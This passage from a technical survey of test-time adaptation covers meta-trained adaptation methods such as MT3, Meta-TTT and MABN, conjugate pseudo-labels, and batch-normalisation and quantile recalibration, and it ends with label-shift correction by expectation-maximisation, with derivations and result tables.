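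$$e_1 e_2\,(v\cdot w)\,\|x\|^2.$$

It is positive if both predictions are wrong in the same direction and the two branches use the features in similar ways.

Sun and colleagues then measured agreement in their real network on 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Across these 75 test sets, the average inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in error, or 0.89 when the network adapted online. This is strong evidence that agreement predicts which shifts adaptation will help with, although averages over whole test sets are weak evidence about individual images.

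### Meta-training on two views of one image

Joint training of this kind does nothing to make the gradients agree. *MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) added an outer loop to make them agree. It also replaced the rotation task, because some images look much the same at every angle.

Their unlabelled loss comes from a method called BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent). The program makes two altered views of an image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. From each view, the network computes a vector $z$ and, with an extra small network, a prediction $r$ of the other view's vector. The loss compares directions:

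$$L_u = d(r_1, z_2) + d(r_2, z_1), \qquad d(a,b) = 2 - 2\,\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

$r_1$ and $r_2$ come from the parameters that the inner loop is changing, while $z_1$ and $z_2$ come from the starting parameters and act as fixed targets. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after it is cropped or recoloured, so a network that lowers this loss should come to depend less on details such as framing and colour.

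In the inner loop, the model takes one step on a batch of eight training images. All eight receive the same random combination of blur, noise, brightness change and flipping, so each batch simulates a separate domain. The outer loop measures the classification error on those eight images after the step, averages it over four batches and differentiates through the step. The outer loss also includes a small multiple of $L_u$ to train the parts of the network that the classifier doesn't use. At test time, the model takes one step on 32 pairs of views of a single image, classifies that image and resets.

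The table shows each trained model's average percentage accuracy at the worst severity, before and after its test-time steps. The first row contains Sun and colleagues' results, and the other two come from Bartler and colleagues' experiments.

| Training and unlabelled loss | CIFAR-10-C, before | CIFAR-10-C, after | CIFAR-100-C, before | CIFAR-100-C, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, rotation | 66.7 | 69.0 | – | – |
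| Joint training, two views | 74.0 | 73.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 |
| Meta-training, two views (MT3) | 71.4 | 75.6 | 39.3 | 40.3 |

After joint training, one step on the two-view loss slightly lowered average accuracy, with drops on 9 of the 15 corruptions, and ten steps lowered the average further. After meta-training, a step on the same kind of loss raised accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, by 4.2 points on average. This is about the clearest evidence available that meta-training can make an unhelpful unlabelled loss useful.

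The practical gain is smaller, though, because meta-training lowered the model's accuracy before adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, MT3 ends up only 1.6 points above the jointly trained model that never adapts, and on CIFAR-100-C it ends up 0.9 points above. An ordinary classifier scored 64.3% on CIFAR-10-C, so most of MT3's improvement over it comes from the altered training images and the second task. Some of those alterations, such as noise and brightness changes, resemble the test corruptions.

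Resetting the model after every image also lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues' online version, which takes one step per image without resetting, averaged about 79.6% accuracy on the same corruptions with the simpler rotation task. But it needs a stream of images that share a corruption, whereas MT3 can handle a different corruption in every image.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2022) reports that self-learning methods, such as entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling (using the model's own predictions as labels), outperform test-time training and MT3. Self-learning methods can work with an ordinary classifier and need no second task.

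### Raising and lowering entropy at once

A model can lower entropy by assigning nearly every image to the same few classes, especially if the batch is small or contains few classes. Rotation prediction doesn't have this shortcut. In *Meta-TTT*, Tao, Shen and Mondal (2025) tried to block it by training some parameters in the normalisation layers to lower entropy and others to raise it.

Each of these layers uses a weighted average of the stored source statistics and those of the current batch. The inner step can change the weight for each channel, along with the layer's scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. It treats images differently according to the model's confidence:

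- If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the predicted class serves as a pseudo-label, and all the adapted parameters move to lower the cross-entropy against it.
- For the other images, the shifts in the last normalisation layer move to raise the entropy of the predictions, and the remaining adapted parameters move to lower it.

The last layer's shifts add the same amount to every image's features just before classification, so they act much like part of the classifier. Raising entropy there counters a bias towards a few classes. The earlier parameters can then lower entropy only by producing features that separate the images more clearly. Tao and colleagues derive this scheme from a bound on target error. Raising entropy over the classifier gives an upper estimate of the distance between the domains, and lowering entropy over the features reduces that distance.

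The outer step minimises cross-entropy on labelled source images. The program randomly rescales and shifts some channels near the input to vary the domains. Tao and colleagues tested the method on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They added one part of the method at a time and measured percentage accuracy on the target domains.

| Version | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
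|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, mixed statistics and entropy minimisation | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| With meta-training added | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| With simulated shifts added | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| With entropy raised and lowered | 85.4 | 86.7 |

Here meta-training did the opposite of what it did in MT3. It improved the unadapted model by 4.5 points and the adapted one by only 1.2, so the benefit of adapting shrank from 4.6 points to 1.2. With simulated shifts, the benefit was only 0.3 points. The outer loop therefore mostly learned a better fixed model. The two-way loss, which raises and lowers entropy, brought the benefit back to 1.3 points, so it does seem to improve the adaptation step.

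The error also depends on which shifts raise entropy. On images with heavy Gaussian noise, it was 25.2% when only the last layer's shifts raised entropy, 26.7% when every layer's shifts did, and 27.8% when none did.

The comparison with Tent is less convincing. On CIFAR-10-C, Tao and colleagues report 14.9% error for Meta-TTT and 31.0% for Tent, but Wang and colleagues originally reported an error slightly below 14.9% for Tent. Their error for Tent on CIFAR-100-C was also slightly below Meta-TTT's 38.5%. The networks and test procedures differ, but Tent can clearly do much better than it did in Tao and colleagues' comparison.

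### Learning the loss itself

One can learn the loss in the outer loop instead of designing it by hand. *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (Goyal, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this to find out what the best loss looks like. As in ARM's learned-loss version, a small network supplies the inner loss, and the outer loop trains that network to reduce the classifier's error after the inner step.

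Goyal and colleagues trained the loss on labelled images with four kinds of corruption, then used it to adapt a CIFAR-10 classifier to 15 others. The error was 12.35%, compared with 13.14% for Tent. When they varied one logit and plotted the learned loss, the curve looked almost exactly like entropy. They could fit it with

$$s\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(a/T)\big),$$

where $a$ is the vector of logits, $s$ is a scale and $T$ is a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Adapting with this fitted formula gave 12.32% error. The small network could have represented far more complicated losses, but it gained nothing over entropy with a well-chosen scale and temperature.

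The result held for different classifier architectures and outer losses. It changed only when the classifier had been trained with squared loss instead of cross-entropy. In that case, the learned loss was close to a negative quadratic and gave 13.48% error, compared with 14.57% for entropy.

Goyal and colleagues don't recommend learning a loss in this way, because it requires labelled examples of shifted data. Tuning the temperature also requires labelled validation data, so a developer without any must guess the value.

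### Why cross-entropy leads to entropy

Goyal and colleagues explain the pattern with a general recipe. Many supervised losses have the form

$$\ell(a,y) = f(a) - y\cdot a$$

for some function $f$ of the logits, where $y$ is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is one of them. Since $\log p_c = a_c - \log\sum_k e^{a_k}$ and the entries of $y$ add up to one,

$$-\sum_c y_c\log p_c = \log\sum_k e^{a_k} - \sum_c y_c a_c,$$

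so $f(a) = \log\sum_k e^{a_k}$.

A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly, which means that its logits nearly minimise this loss for each training example. At a minimum, the gradient $\nabla f(a) - y$ is zero, so $y = \nabla f(a)$. The right-hand side depends only on the model's output, so it can stand in for a missing label. Goyal and colleagues call it the conjugate pseudo-label. Substituting it gives the unlabelled loss

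$$L_u(a) = f(a) - \nabla f(a)\cdot a.$$

The name comes from the convex conjugate $f^*(y) = \max_a\{y\cdot a - f(a)\}$. The minimum of $\ell$ for a given $y$ is $-f^*(y)$, and $L_u(a)$ equals $-f^*(\nabla f(a))$.

For cross-entropy, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_c$ is $e^{a_c}/\sum_k e^{a_k}$, which is the softmax probability $p_c$. Therefore

$$L_u = \log\sum_k e^{a_k} - \sum_c p_c a_c = -\sum_c p_c\Big(a_c - \log\sum_k e^{a_k}\Big) = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c = H(p).$$

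So Tent's loss is cross-entropy with the model's own probabilities in place of the labels. For squared loss, $f(a) = \tfrac12\|a\|^2$, so the pseudo-label is $a$ itself and $L_u = -\tfrac12\|a\|^2$, the negative quadratic that the outer loop found.

The pseudo-label has to change along with the model. If a program treated $p$ as a fixed target, the gradient of the cross-entropy would be $p - p = 0$ and the model would not move. Differentiating through both gives

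$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a_c} = -\,p_c\Big(a_c - \sum_k p_k a_k\Big).$$

A step that lowers entropy therefore raises the logits that are above their probability-weighted average and lowers the rest. In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, this average is 1.58, and the step moves the logits in proportion to +0.28, −0.14 and −0.14. A supervised step would move them in proportion to $y - p$. The inner product of these two directions is 0.14 if the first class is correct and about −0.28 if either of the other classes is correct.

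Over many images with these logits, the two losses agree on average only if the first class is correct more than 67% of the time, the probability the model gives it. If each image's logits moved independently, lowering entropy would help only an underconfident model. It would also never change the top class, because that class's logit rises most. Gains in accuracy must therefore come from the parameters that images share, through which a step driven mainly by clear images can also change the predictions for doubtful ones.

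The recipe explains the form of the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works. Goyal and colleagues assume that the source parameters are already a reasonable approximation to the best ones for the target domain. Wang and Wibisono (2022), in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-Labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, proved a guarantee for a simple case. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a linear model predicts the class from the sign of $w\cdot x$. The best $w$ points along $\mu$. With squared loss, the conjugate update is

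$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(w\cdot x)\,x.$$

On average, the update increases the component of $w$ along $\mu$ faster than any other component, so $w$ turns towards the best direction. The proof assumes the source model already does better than guessing on the target data.

Hard pseudo-labels, which use only the predicted class, pull $w\cdot x$ towards 1 or −1. Wang and Wibisono show that the update can settle while $w$ still points partly in a useless direction. But their counterexample has no noise, so $w$ would still classify every input correctly. With logistic or exponential loss, both kinds of label lead to the best direction.

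### Using the same loss in both loops

MT3 and Meta-TTT use labels to check the effect of the inner step, but only on shifts that their developers simulate during training. In the language models of Tandon and colleagues, both loops can minimise the same loss. If $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy for predicting the token (a word or piece of a word) at position $t$ from the text before it, the two loops in the simplest version of the method are

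$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\nabla\ell_t(\theta_{t-1}), \qquad J(\theta_0) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_{t-1}).$$

Each $\ell_t$ first scores the current parameters and then, once the token is known, updates them. These updates help only if what the model learns from one passage carries over to the next, and the outer loop trains for this transfer.

Tandon and colleagues compared next-token prediction as the inner loss with a loss from earlier work, in which each layer learns to reconstruct one transformation of its input from another. In models with 760 million parameters, prediction loss was 2.827 with no test-time steps, about 2.819 with layer-by-layer reconstruction and 2.806 with next-token prediction. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the inner loss to next-token prediction, even though the outer loop was training for next-token prediction in both cases.

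Each update step compresses the text into the parameters and discards details that seem irrelevant. When a text of about 128,000 tokens contained a hidden passkey, the largest model retrieved it 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention. Training on texts of about 8,000 tokens was also 3.4 times slower than with full attention, because it requires computing gradients of gradients.

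Another drawback is that the gradient of the next-token loss has to travel back from the model's output. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses a substitute loss that takes less computation because each adapted layer can compute it locally. The layer learns to associate its activations at one position with its own input at the next position, which already reflects the next token. The outer loss is still next-token cross-entropy.

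This approach no longer makes the two losses exactly equal, but it works on released models after some further training. It raised scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, by 2.9 to 4.1 points in four models. Scores were at least five points lower at every text length when the targets combined five neighbouring positions, so the usefulness of even a local substitute depends heavily on how closely it follows the real task.

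### An outer loop without labels

An image classifier never receives the correct label after its prediction, and a developer who adapts someone else's model may have no labelled source data either. *MetaTPT* (Lei, Du and colleagues, 2025) has two loops, and neither uses labels. It adapts CLIP, which matches images to short descriptions, and several models built on CLIP. It changes only the prompts, learned vectors that the model receives along with its normal input.

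Both loops run at test time, separately for each image:

1. The inner loop adjusts 64 geometric transformations of the image, such as stretching, shearing and moving it. It lowers the entropy of the predictions while keeping the average features close to those of the original image. A second set of 64 transformations follows the first as a moving average.
2. The outer loop holds the transformations fixed and changes the prompts so that the two sets of views produce similar predictions and features.

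Fixed transformations can crop out the part of an image that matters. For example, a random crop might keep the spider and lose the cobweb the model is supposed to recognise. Learning the transformations should avoid this.

Lei and colleagues' method alternates between its loops without passing a gradient through the inner update, so it has no meta-gradient of the kind that MT3 uses, although they describe it as meta-learning. With one of the models, alternating averaged 69.3% on ten datasets, about half a point more than the 68.8% from updating the prompts and transformations together on the sum of the two losses. The final prediction also averages over the transformed views, which may account for part of the remaining gain.

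Anyone can apply the method to a released model without retraining it. Across four variants of ImageNet, the method raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.2% to 62.2%, while an earlier method with fixed transformations reached 60.8%.

Neither loop can detect when predictions become more consistent but less accurate. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, MetaTPT lowered the accuracy of one of the models, CoOp, from 46.4% to 41.7%. An outer loop with labels would have penalised that update if its training shifts had included a similar one.

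## Adjusting feature layers for covariate shift

A loss computed without labels can help only if the parameters it updates can undo the covariate shift. Batch normalisation has two learned parameters per channel, a scale and an offset, which can exactly reverse a common kind of shift that rescales each channel and adds a constant to it.

### Undoing a change in one channel

Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on source images. The layer normalises a response of 7 to $(7-4)/2 = 1.5$ and a response of 2 to −1. A new camera then halves every response and adds 3, so the same two scenes produce 6.5 and 4. Using the stored source statistics, the layer normalises these to 1.25 and 0.

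But the camera has also changed the channel's mean to $0.5\times 4+3=5$ and its standard deviation to 1. Normalising with these gives 1.5 and −1 again. The same holds whenever each response $x$ becomes $ax+b$ with $a>0$. The mean becomes $a\mu+b$, the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, and

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The correction needs only the mean and standard deviation of the target responses, not the values of $a$ and $b$.

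The layer could also keep its source statistics and change its scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. The output is the same if

$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_T}, \qquad \beta' = \beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu_S-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}.$$

If $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ in the example, their new values are 2 and −1, which turn 1.25 and 0 into 1.5 and −1. Changing the scale and shift can therefore make the same correction as replacing the statistics, though it usually requires gradient steps on an unlabelled loss.

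### Replacing the statistics

*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposed normalising with the statistics of the test batch. In the same month, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested the idea on 25 image networks in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) and found improvements in every family of architectures. Computing the statistics from all the images with the same corruption raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%.

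This result also suggests that corruptions such as noise and blur do not destroy the features the network relies on, since rescaling could not have restored lost features.

The method failed roughly where we would expect from the one-channel argument. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, the error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because one mean and variance can't undo many different changes. The method also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong, where the error stayed above 99%. Networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images gained nothing either, probably because their features were already stable under the corruptions.

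### Why small batches cause trouble

A batch mean estimated from $n$ independent responses has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the channel's responses. Normalisation divides by $\sigma$, so every normalised response in the channel is off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If each image counted as one independent response, this error would be 0.35 for eight images and 0.18 for 32. Each image actually supplies one response per position in each channel, but responses within an image are similar, so they reduce the error less than the same number of independent responses would. A dozen photographs from one wildlife camera might also all show the same species, in which case the mean would partly reflect the animal rather than the camera. These errors occur in every channel of every normalisation layer.

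In Schneider and colleagues' tests, new statistics needed about eight images to do better than no adaptation, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that 32 images were enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

For smaller batches, one can mix the old and new statistics:

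$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\hat\mu_T,$$

and likewise for the variance. Here $\hat\mu_T$ is the batch mean, and $N$ sets the weight of the source statistics, as if the batch contained $N$ extra source images. The expected squared error of the mixed mean is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2+n\,\sigma_T^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from using the old mean, and the second comes from sampling noise. The error is lowest at $N=\sigma_T^2/(\mu_T-\mu_S)^2$, so the old statistics should get more weight when the shift is small.

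In the example, the mean moved by a full standard deviation of the target responses, so the best $N$ is 1 and the old mean gets little weight. If it had moved by only a quarter of a standard deviation, the best $N$ would be 16. With eight images and $\sigma_T=1$, the expected squared error would be 0.125 for the batch mean alone, 0.063 for the old mean and 0.042 for the mixture. Under a mild shift, replacing the old statistics with those of a small batch can therefore be worse than keeping the old ones.

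Schneider and colleagues recommend values of $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. With $N=16$, adapting to even a single image helped.

### MABN: learning the scale and shift instead

Wu and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by not re-estimating the statistics at all. Their method, MABN (Meta-Adaptive Batch Normalization), works as follows:

1. **Joint training.** The network has a main branch for the labelled task and an auxiliary branch for BYOL, the two-view loss that MT3 also uses. Wu and colleagues mix the data from all the source domains and train the whole network on the supervised loss plus 0.1 times the BYOL loss. The normalisation layers accumulate their source statistics during this stage.
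2. **Freezing.** They then fix the weights and the source statistics, which leaves only the scales and shifts to learn.
3. **Inner step.** On an unlabelled support set from one source domain, they take a gradient step on the BYOL loss.
4. **Outer step.** They measure the adapted network's joint loss on a separate labelled query set from the same domain and use its gradient to update the original $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The joint loss includes BYOL because the auxiliary branch has scales and shifts of its own, which the supervised loss can't train.
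5. **Deployment.** For each new domain, the model takes the inner step once, on 12 images for a wildlife camera or 32 images in the other datasets. It then discards the auxiliary branch, so predictions cost no more than before.

The method updates only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ because of an earlier observation that a network's weights mostly hold information about the classes, while its normalisation layers hold information about the domain. If that is right, updating only these parameters should adapt the model to a new camera without disturbing its ability to recognise animals.

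Wu and colleagues tested MABN on five WILDS datasets. The table compares it with ordinary training, the best of ARM's three versions on each measure, and Meta-DMoE, Zhong and colleagues' system of expert networks. PovertyMap is a regression task on satellite images, scored by the worst-case correlation between predictions and true values. The other columns give percentages.

| Method | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 | FMoW, worst case | PovertyMap, worst case |
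|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6 | 31.0 | 70.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 0.45 |
| ARM, best version | 71.4 | 28.6 | 87.2 | 31.2 | 27.2 | 0.49 |
| Meta-DMoE | 77.2 | 34.0 | 91.4 | 29.8 | 35.4 | 0.51 |
| MABN | 78.4 | 38.3 | 92.4 | 32.7 | 36.6 | 0.56 |

MABN leads on every measure. Its lead over Meta-DMoE on Camelyon17 is smaller than the variation between training runs, but its lead in macro F1 on iWildCam is well above that variation. On FMoW, where ARM did worse than ordinary training, MABN gains four points.

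### Which parts of MABN matter

Wu and colleagues also varied the training and the choice of adapted parameters on iWildCam.

| Training | Adapted at test time | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss only | Nothing | 68.7 | 31.3 |
| Joint | Nothing | 70.5 | 33.2 |
| Joint | Scale, shift and statistics | 68.2 | 30.5 |
| Joint | Scale and shift | 71.1 | 33.9 |
| Meta-training | Nothing | 74.7 | 36.8 |
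| Meta-training | Scale, shift and statistics | 75.9 | 36.8 |
| Meta-training | Scale and shift | 78.4 | 38.3 |
| Meta-training | All parameters | 72.0 | 29.4 |

Adapting the scale and shift adds 0.6 points of accuracy after joint training alone and 3.7 points after meta-training. The outer loop therefore made the adaptation step much more useful, as it did in MT3. It also raised the unadapted model's accuracy by 4.2 points, slightly more than half of the total gain, though some of that may come from ten more epochs of training.

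Using more target images didn't make up for the lack of an outer loop in the jointly trained model. Its accuracy stayed about the same however many images the adaptation step used, and sometimes fell below that of the unadapted model.

Re-estimating the statistics turns a small gain into a loss after joint training and removes about two thirds of the accuracy gain after meta-training. The harm is far greater for Tent, whose accuracy on these cameras fell from 75.9% with the source statistics to 33.3% with re-estimated ones. So re-estimation, which accounts for most of Tent's success on corrupted images, is the main source of harm on iWildCam.

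A shuffling test gives the best evidence that the adapted parameters capture something about each camera. Wu and colleagues saved the adapted scales and shifts for every test camera, then gave each camera another's values. Accuracy fell to 72.4%, below the unadapted model's 74.7%. If the step had only improved the model in general, the swap would have done little harm.

MABN is no longer the best method on most of these datasets. *DA-MergeLoRA* (Reid, Chi and colleagues, 2026) starts from CLIP and trains a separate set of small weight changes for each source domain. A second, meta-trained network uses a batch of target images to compute how to combine these changes. The method reaches 96.9% on Camelyon17 and 52.3% on FMoW's worst case, and ties with MABN on PovertyMap. On iWildCam it scores 73.7% accuracy and 33.6% macro F1, both clearly below MABN.

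CLIP alone doesn't provide these gains. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy without further training is 14.9% on iWildCam and 14.5% on FMoW's worst case. Adapting to the target images doesn't explain most of the gains either. When Reid and colleagues replaced the target images with a fixed learned vector, so that every domain got the same combination, the FMoW score fell only from 52.3% to 52.0% and the Camelyon17 score didn't fall, but accuracy on iWildCam dropped by ten points. Adapting seems to help much more when the domains differ a lot, as wildlife cameras do.

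### Transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, so they have no stored statistics to replace. Layer normalisation uses the mean and variance across the channels of one input, so it cancels a change that affects all the channels alike, but not one that raises a single channel in every image.

Meta-training followed by one step on unlabelled data still works. Wu and colleagues applied this method to a vision transformer, adapting its last block with a loss that needs no labels, the error in reconstructing hidden image patches. Accuracy on iWildCam was 74.9%, compared with 71.7% for joint training.

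Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation*, instead add new scales and shifts inside the transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. In each self-attention layer, a token produces a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other token's value it receives:

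$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. A new domain can distort all three, so the model may combine the wrong patches as well as misread each one. The correction has the same form as in batch normalisation, with one scale and one shift per channel:

$$Q'=\gamma Q+\beta,\qquad K'=\gamma K+\beta,\qquad V'=\gamma V+\beta.$$

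In each layer, a small network summarises the image's patches in a "domain token". Another small network computes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from this token and the token the model uses for classification. Because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the image, two images in the same batch can receive different corrections. At test time, gradient steps update both small networks to lower the entropy of fairly confident predictions. A second loss term keeps an image's patch summaries similar, since all its patches share the same corruption.

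On the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, this raised accuracy from 51.0% to 67.5%. Tent reached 62.8%, and SAR, a variant of Tent that filters out unreliable samples and favours flat regions of the loss, reached 63.6%. The best competing method reached 64.5%. The two networks add about 1.7 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model.

Using the factors matters more than where they come from. Computing them from the classification token alone gave 66.7%, so the domain token adds less than a percentage point. Separate factors for $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gave 67.4% and took about 18 minutes instead of 15. Tang and colleagues didn't meta-train their networks, so their result supports adapting a transformer through scales and shifts, but it doesn't show whether an outer loop would help there as it did in MABN.

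### Adapting without gradients

If a covariate shift mostly moves and stretches features, a method may not need gradients to correct it. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) simply keeps a running average of the target features just before the prediction head and subtracts it from each image's features.

This correction requires no source data if the source features average zero, because the average of the target features is then the shift itself. Murphy and colleagues show that the source features do average zero under idealised conditions, which include balanced classes and training long enough for the features of each class to gather around one point. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, but the correction was still close to ideal in a test with Gaussian noise. The cosine similarity between the features of a clean image and its noisy copy averaged −0.44. Subtracting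 the target average raised it to 0.49, while subtracting the true difference between the clean and noisy averages raised it to 0.51.

The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C for a vision transformer and for ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation. Each method adapted to 512 images per corruption.

| Method | ViT-Base | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.6 | 23.7 |
| Tent | 56.3 | 32.1 |
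| SAR | 55.9 | 32.0 |
| NEO | 59.2 | 25.7 |
| NEO with batch-normalisation updates | – | 31.5 |

On the transformer, NEO beat all seven methods that Murphy and colleagues compared it with, and it was the only one that didn't increase running time or peak memory on a small Nvidia computer. But nearly half of its average gain came from low-contrast images, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. Accuracy on the other 14 corruptions rose by about two points on average. This fits the one-channel argument, because lowering the contrast does little more than shift and rescale the pixel values.

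On ResNet-50, re-centring the final features recovers only a small part of what Tent recovers. The stale statistics have already distorted the features in every earlier layer, and subtracting one vector at the end can't repair them.

The transformer comparison also favours methods that learn quickly, because Tent takes only eight steps on 512 images in batches of 64. Tang and colleagues ran Tent on 50,000 images per corruption and measured a gain of nearly 12 points on a similar network. NEO gets almost all of its benefit from the first 64 images. The two papers have different baselines, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that re-centring is better when the model sees few images from a domain and gradient steps are better when it sees many.

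### Matching the whole distribution

While NEO corrects only the mean, *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025) corrects the whole distribution of each channel. Suppose a corruption replaces every response by its square root, so that 1, 4 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3. Shifting and stretching can't recover the original values, because the new values are evenly spaced and the originals weren't. But the order of the responses hasn't changed, so mapping the lowest, middle and highest to the original lowest, middle and highest restores them exactly.

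Their method stores 101 percentiles of each channel, from 0 to 100, computed on 10,000 source images. At test time it computes the same percentiles for the target batch. A response $x$ between the target percentiles $p^T_j$ and $p^T_{j+1}$ moves to the corresponding place between the source percentiles:

$$x' = p^S_j+\frac{x-p^T_j}{p^T_{j+1}-p^T_j}\,\big(p^S_{j+1}-p^S_j\big).$$

Mehrbod and colleagues prove that matching percentiles recovers the source features if the percentiles are exact and the corruption applies an increasing function to each feature. Matching the mean and variance does so only if that function is a straight line. Requiring an increasing function is still a strong assumption. Random noise, for example, changes the order of the responses, and no mapping applied to each channel separately can restore it.

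The table gives percentage accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with batches of 128 images.

| Network | No adaptation | New batch statistics | Tent | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 19.4 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 32.6 | – | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| ViT-Base, pre-trained on a larger dataset | 40.6 | – | 34.1 | 45.6 |
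| ViT-Base, trained on ImageNet only | 24.6 | – | 24.6 | 29.0 |

In the network with batch normalisation, matching the full distribution adds only about a point of accuracy over matching the mean and variance, so most of the correctable damage there is a change in mean and variance. The gains are larger in networks that have no batch statistics to replace. On CIFAR-100-C, with the same batch size and severity, quantile matching was slightly less accurate than new batch statistics (55.7% against 56.4%), and SAR was more accurate than both (58.7%).

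These results are only weak evidence against gradient-based adaptation, because Mehrbod and colleagues reset Tent and SAR after every batch and allowed them one gradient step per batch. This is a fair test of episodic adaptation, but it prevents Tent from accumulating the changes that help it in a long stream.

Quantile matching also makes the small-batch problem worse, because extreme values are harder to estimate than a mean. The lowest of 128 responses is rarely as low as the lowest of 10,000, so the method stretches the ends of the distribution too far. Mehrbod and colleagues therefore estimate the source extremes from many random samples of 100 responses. With batches of 128, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 30.8% to 33.7%.

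Neither paper tests its method on the wildlife camera images, where new batch statistics do the most harm and MABN's single gradient step adds 3.7 points. NEO might work better there than new batch statistics because it estimates only one average. On ImageNet-C, adapting with NEO on 50 images from a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points.

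## Adjusting output layers for label shift and calibration

In a pure label shift, the class frequencies change, and so does the right answer in doubtful cases. Feature layers can't correct for this because the inputs within each class look the same as before. An output layer can correct for it exactly if the model was calibrated on the source domain and the new frequencies are known.

### The log-frequency correction

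Let $p$ be the source distribution and $q$ the target distribution. Under label shift $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$, so applying Bayes' rule once in each domain gives

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,q(y)}{q(x)}=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes it. Multiplying a softmax probability by $q(y)/p(y)$ is the same as adding the logarithm of that ratio to the logit:

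$$a'_y=a_y+\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Bao, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adaptive Test-Time Personalization for Federated Learning* that a network can make this change entirely in the bias of its last layer, which has one number per class.

Suppose a classifier trained on two equally common classes gives the first a probability of 0.6, and that class then falls to 10% of cases. The ratios $q(y)/p(y)$ are 0.2 and 1.8, so the new probability is

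$$\frac{0.6\times0.2}{0.6\times0.2+0.4\times1.8}=\frac{0.12}{0.84}\approx0.143.$$

The classifier should now choose the second class. It should choose the first only when its original probability was above 0.9.

The same derivation works even if the model doesn't output the exact $p(y\mid x)$. Label shift also leaves the distribution of the model's outputs within each class unchanged, so the output can replace $x$. This requires a strong form of calibration, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls complete calibration. Among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, each class must occur as often as its listed probability. Checking only the top class's probability is not enough.

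Without calibration, the correction is applied to inaccurate probabilities. If an overconfident classifier had given 0.9 when the true probability was 0.6, the correction would have produced 0.5 instead of 0.143.

### Estimating the frequencies by expectation-maximisation

The obvious estimate of the new frequencies is the average of the model's predictions on the target data, but these predictions still reflect the old frequencies. Expectation-maximisation (EM) removes that influence gradually. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe the procedure, which dates from 2002:

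1. Start with the source frequencies as the estimate of $q(y)$.
2. Correct every target prediction with the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected predictions to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

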